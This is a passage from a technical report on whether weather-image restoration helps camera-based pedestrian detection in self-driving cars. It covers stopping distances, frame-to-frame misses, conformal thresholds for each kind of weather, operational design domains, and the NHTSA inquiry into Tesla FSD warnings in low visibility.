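Restoration that takes 100 milliseconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance and raises the impact speed to about 21 km/h. But if the restored image lets the detector find the pedestrian at 40 metres, the car stops just short of him despite the delay. Restoration that takes $\tau$ seconds is worthwhile here only if it extends the distance of first detection by more than $v\tau$, the distance the car travels in that time. At 50 km/h, the derainer PW-FNet, which takes an estimated 0.4 seconds per full frame, would have to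 add more than 5.6 metres to the detection distance. NeRD-Rain, which takes about 3 seconds, would have to add about 42 metres, more than the stopping distance.

Slowing down has a larger effect than most restoration could. The table uses the same response time and braking, and its last column gives the fraction of an object's contrast that remains at the stopping distance in fog with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre.

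| Speed | Stopping distance | Added by a 100 ms delay | Contrast left in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 0.8 m | 71% |
| 50 km/h | 38 m | 1.4 m | 47% |
| 80 km/h | 84 m | 2.2 m | 19% |
| 100 km/h | 124 m | 2.8 m | 8% |

A detector that works in this fog at 30 km/h may therefore be useless at 100 km/h. In the example of the pedestrian at 35 metres, driving at 47 km/h instead of 50 would have avoided the collision.

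The pedestrians a car has to find in time are also small in the image. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide measures about 45 × 13 pixels at 38 metres, and counts as a small object under the COCO rules beyond about 29 metres. A restoration program could therefore make a car less safe if it improves the overall mAP but lowers the score for small objects, as InstructIR nearly did on darkened photographs.

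Neither Li and colleagues nor Hnewa and Radha reported the distance at which their detectors first found an object, so their results can't be used to calculate how many metres of warning a vehicle would lose.

### Misses that persist from frame to frame

A detector with 60% recall for pedestrians might find every pedestrian in 60% of the frames, or it might find the same 60% of pedestrians in every frame. Recall is equal in both cases, but in the second the car never detects the other 40% of pedestrians.

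Successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is more likely to miss them in the next. At ten frames per second, ten misses in a row mean a full second without a detection. If the chance of a miss in any one frame is 40%, and a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row is $0.4 \times 0.9^9$, or about 15%. If misses were independent, it would be $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000.

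How long a detector keeps missing an object probably depends on the kind of weather. Rain streaks move between frames, so an object hidden in one may be visible in the next. A drop on the lens can stay for many seconds, and fog can last for the whole journey. Restoration might shorten a run of misses, particularly if it uses several video frames. It might also prolong one, because a program that replaces a faint pedestrian with empty road is likely to keep doing so while the pedestrian remains faint.

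Even when misses are independent from frame to frame, the car travels farther before it reacts. Driving software often waits for several detections before it acts, so that a single false alarm does not make the car brake. If it waits for three in a row, a detector with 90% recall needs 3.7 frames on average, and one with 60% recall needs 9.1. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 5 metres in the first case and 13 in the second.

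The early rain experiments scored still images, so they could not measure how often a detector misses an object in several frames in a row. The drone-tracking tests in fog used video, but their score adds up misses over all frames, so ten isolated misses count the same as ten in a row.

### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the confidence threshold is the simplest way to miss fewer objects, because it requires no restoration or retraining. In November 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* described a way to set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, with a guaranteed limit on the average share of objects missed.

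The method is called conformal risk control. It starts with $n$ labelled calibration images from one kind of weather and an unchanged detector, here a large YOLOv8. For a threshold $\tau$, let $L_i(\tau)$ be the share of the real objects in image $i$ for which the detector has no matching box with a confidence of at least $\tau$. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average of these shares. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

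$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With $\alpha = 20\%$ and 128 calibration images, the average miss rate on those images may be at most 19.4%. With ten images it may be only 12%, and with three or fewer no threshold qualifies.

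The expected miss rate on a new image is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them.

The researchers used a limit of 20% and tested the thresholds on images they had not used for calibration:

| Test images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
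|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Its own | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | From clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | Its own | Within the limit | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the limit in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the DAWN images. Separate thresholds solved this problem but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, or 16 to 62 per second at ten frames per second. Many would lie outside the car's path, some would last only one frame, and a few might be real objects that the annotators had skipped, but a car still could not brake for all of them. At night, 117 false boxes per image would leave the rest of the software with little useful information.

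The limit also protects pedestrians less than it seems. People are so rare in DAWN that a detector could miss every one and still stay far below 20%, if people were spread evenly over the images. A manufacturer would need a separate limit for pedestrians and a larger image set to calibrate it.

Lowering the confidence threshold cannot recover objects for which the detector draws no usable box. Even when the researchers kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, between 11% and 18% of objects remained undetected, so a limit of 5% on missed objects would be unattainable. The method also requires the vehicle to know what the weather is. The researchers tried to estimate this from the camera image, but their estimates did not distinguish fog from other conditions.

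The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble those in the calibration set, which may not hold in real weather. Bad weather lasts for many minutes, so a car that drives into fog denser than any in the calibration set will receive hundreds of unfamiliar images in a row. The miss rate on that drive could be unacceptable even if the average over all foggy drives is acceptable.

The researchers propose a second method in which the user sets the exchange rate between the two kinds of error. If $M$ is the number of missed objects, $F$ the number of false alarms and $\lambda$ the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, the cost is

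$$C = \lambda M + F.$$

Keeping a box that has a probability $p$ of being a real object costs $1 - p$ false alarms on average, while dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The software should therefore keep the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. It would keep the dark smudge in the earlier example, which had a 17% chance of being a pedestrian, unless a restoration program had already removed it. With $\lambda = 3$, the cut-off is 25%, and the software would discard the smudge.

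A second program estimates $p$ from the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, the boxes around it and some of the detector's internal numbers. It was trained on 21,831 ordinary BDD100K images, and its estimates were too low in fog. Of the boxes in foggy DAWN images with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off, 17% were real objects. The rule therefore discards some boxes in fog that it should keep, which is less safe than keeping too many.

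By this measure, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no benefit. Their combined penalty for misses and false alarms was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This does not contradict the fog result, because the two methods have different aims. A single exchange rate allows more misses in fog if finding the missing objects would cause too many false alarms, while a fixed limit on misses applies however many false alarms result. For a car, the fixed limit is easier to defend, but it is of little use if false alarms then make the car brake every few seconds. The researchers plan to add a miss limit to the exchange rate but have not yet tested this.

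The experiment did not involve image restoration, but the same method would test a restoration program better than mAP does. Engineers could keep misses below 20% and compare the number of false alarms with and without restoration. Restoration changes the detector's confidence scores, so they would first have to recalibrate the thresholds on restored images.

### Weather outside a vehicle's limits

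When neither a lower threshold nor a lower speed gives enough warning, the vehicle should not be driving itself. Engineers define its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. The domain of a driverless taxi might include drizzle, for example, but exclude fog with visibility below 200 metres. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. In fog with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, that distance is about 150 metres, so this fog would be outside the taxi's domain.

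The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector that works as designed may still miss a pedestrian in fog because it is not good enough for the situation. The standard calls a circumstance that sets off such a failure, here the fog, a triggering condition. Engineers are supposed to identify these conditions, judge the risk from each, and improve the system or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They also have to search for conditions not yet identified.

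Under this approach, a restoration program is a new component with its own weaknesses. It may stop fog of some densities from being a triggering condition, but a pattern of drops that it turns into a false car would be a new triggering condition. Testing the detector or the restoration program alone would not find such a case, so engineers would have to test the whole pipeline, in clear weather as well as bad.

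A limit on driving in fog is useful only if the vehicle can detect the fog. If a person is supervising, the system must also warn them early enough to stop. Suppose a driver who has been relying on the system needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. At 100 km/h on a wet road, the car then needs about 180 metres to stop, including the 83 metres it travels before braking starts. In dense fog, an obstacle becomes visible only at a shorter distance than this, so a warning given at that point is too late.

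### The US inquiry into Tesla's cameras

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system warns drivers in time when its cameras have poor visibility. The system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software called degradation detection, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

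NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, based on four crash reports, to assess whether Tesla's FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond properly, and whether similar crashes had occurred. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 and opened an engineering analysis the same day. By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and will also examine six newer incidents. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

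In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these crashes, the system seems to have missed an object and also did not detect that it was likely to miss one.

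The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many kilometres FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, so the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot be turned into a crash rate. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes in a uniform way. The findings are evidence of a fault in how the system warns drivers, but they do not show how common that fault is or how human drivers would have done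 in the same conditions.

The inquiry also provides little evidence about rain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, limits it to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear itself, and gives ordinary rain as an example of what wipers can clear. NHTSA does not attribute any of the crashes to image restoration.

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for figures that detection studies usually leave out. Tesla must state the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances could be used directly in a stopping calculation. NHTSA also asks how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver.

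Two other requests concern the balance between missed detections and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is a false alarm, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it.

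### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Much of Tesla's case is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for one entire reply, so there is no public version of it. NHTSA considers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. It has asked for all related material, but readers cannot tell from the title alone what the document concludes.

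Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout. NHTSA quotes both statements in its letter and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. According to Jalopnik, Musk said Tesla removed radar because vision had become so good that radar only made the combined signal noisier. He also argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

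Human drivers also have trouble in fog, so comparing FSD with them is partly fair. But a careful driver slows down when they cannot see, and the crashes raise doubts about whether FSD can detect when visibility is too poor.

Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the method, a list of the cars and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Even if the method works against glare, it may not help in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

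Tesla also relies on its overall crash statistics. According to company figures reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Teslas with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 699,000 miles for the average US vehicle. Teslas driven manually with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million miles, so FSD's advantage over them is smaller, a factor of about 2.4 to 2.7.

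Such totals can hide a serious weakness in bad weather. If 1% of the miles are in poor visibility and the crash rate on those miles is ten times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 9%. Drivers may also switch FSD off when the weather turns bad, which would improve its figures and worsen those for manual driving. Answering NHTSA's concern would require figures broken down by visibility.

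Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply to the letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the details of each crash and unnecessary braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the inquiry as an engineering analysis and included no resulting recall in its timeline.

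Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to selected customers in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) quotes Tesla's claims that the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and adjusts its speed better in bad weather. According to the release notes, driver monitoring works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving modes. Less strict monitoring makes a timely warning about poor visibility more important, because the driver may be paying less attention.

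### Whether restoration could hide the problem

Restoring the camera image could interfere with software that monitors visibility. Suppose that software issues a warning when the contrast between objects and their background falls too low. A good dehazer restores that contrast, so if the software reads the dehazed image, it measures the contrast of a clear day and issues no warning, even though the fog has destroyed much of the information about distant objects. The software might still be able to detect the fog from the noise that dehazing amplifies, but not if the restoration program removes that noise too.

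Restoration can raise a detector's confidence in a wrong answer, as it did when a detector labeled a cow as a horse after deraining. Giving the monitoring software the unrestored image would therefore not help a system that estimates visibility from the detector's confidence.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether restoration delays or suppresses such warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla a related question, whether photon counting led it to change the thresholds at which its visibility failsafes trigger. Photon counting concerns how the camera's signal is processed, but NHTSA does not identify it as image restoration in the letter, and Tesla's answer is not public. Researchers could easily run a basic experiment by playing recordings of gradually thickening fog to the same monitoring software, with and without a dehazer, and noting the fog density at which it first gives a warning.

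Until someone does this, a manufacturer should not assume that restoration lets a vehicle drive safely in worse weather. A dehazer that helps the detector a little could still make the car less safe overall if it also keeps the car driving at full speed in fog that would otherwise have triggered a warning.

### Flooded roads and storm pauses

Heavy rain can make driving dangerous even when it hides nothing from the cameras. A flooded road may be clearly visible, but the driving system still has to recognise that the smooth grey surface is water, judge how deep it is and decide not to enter. An ordinary object detector is not designed to do this, and removing rain streaks from the image would not reveal the depth. Tesla lists avoiding deep standing water among the improvements in version 15, separately from its handling of bad weather.

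Waymo paused its driverless taxi service during storms in May and November 2026. Such a pause keeps vehicles out of conditions the operator considers too risky. It does not show that rain made the detectors miss objects, because floodwater alone would be reason enough to stop. A better derainer would therefore not necessarily have kept the taxis on the road.

Stopping in bad weather is easier for a company that runs its own fleet than for one that sells cars to the public. The fleet operator can watch the forecast and call in every vehicle before a storm arrives, without relying on each car to detect the rain. A privately owned car with driver assistance has only its own sensors, any weather data it receives, and a driver who may not know the system's limits.

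### Weather limits for drones

The ordinary US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require visibility of at least three statute miles (about 4.8 kilometres) from the control station. By the same 5% definition of visibility, that corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.0006 per metre, so an object 100 metres away keeps 94% of its contrast. A drone flown within this limit will seldom have to detect nearby objects through fog thick enough to need a dehazer.

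Most of the fog in the drone experiments was far denser. The results still matter for operators with special permission and for drones that encounter fog in flight, though these drones mainly need to detect obstacles well enough to land. The results matter more for ground cameras that look for intruding drones, since they have to work in all weather and the intruder's pilot may ignore the rules.
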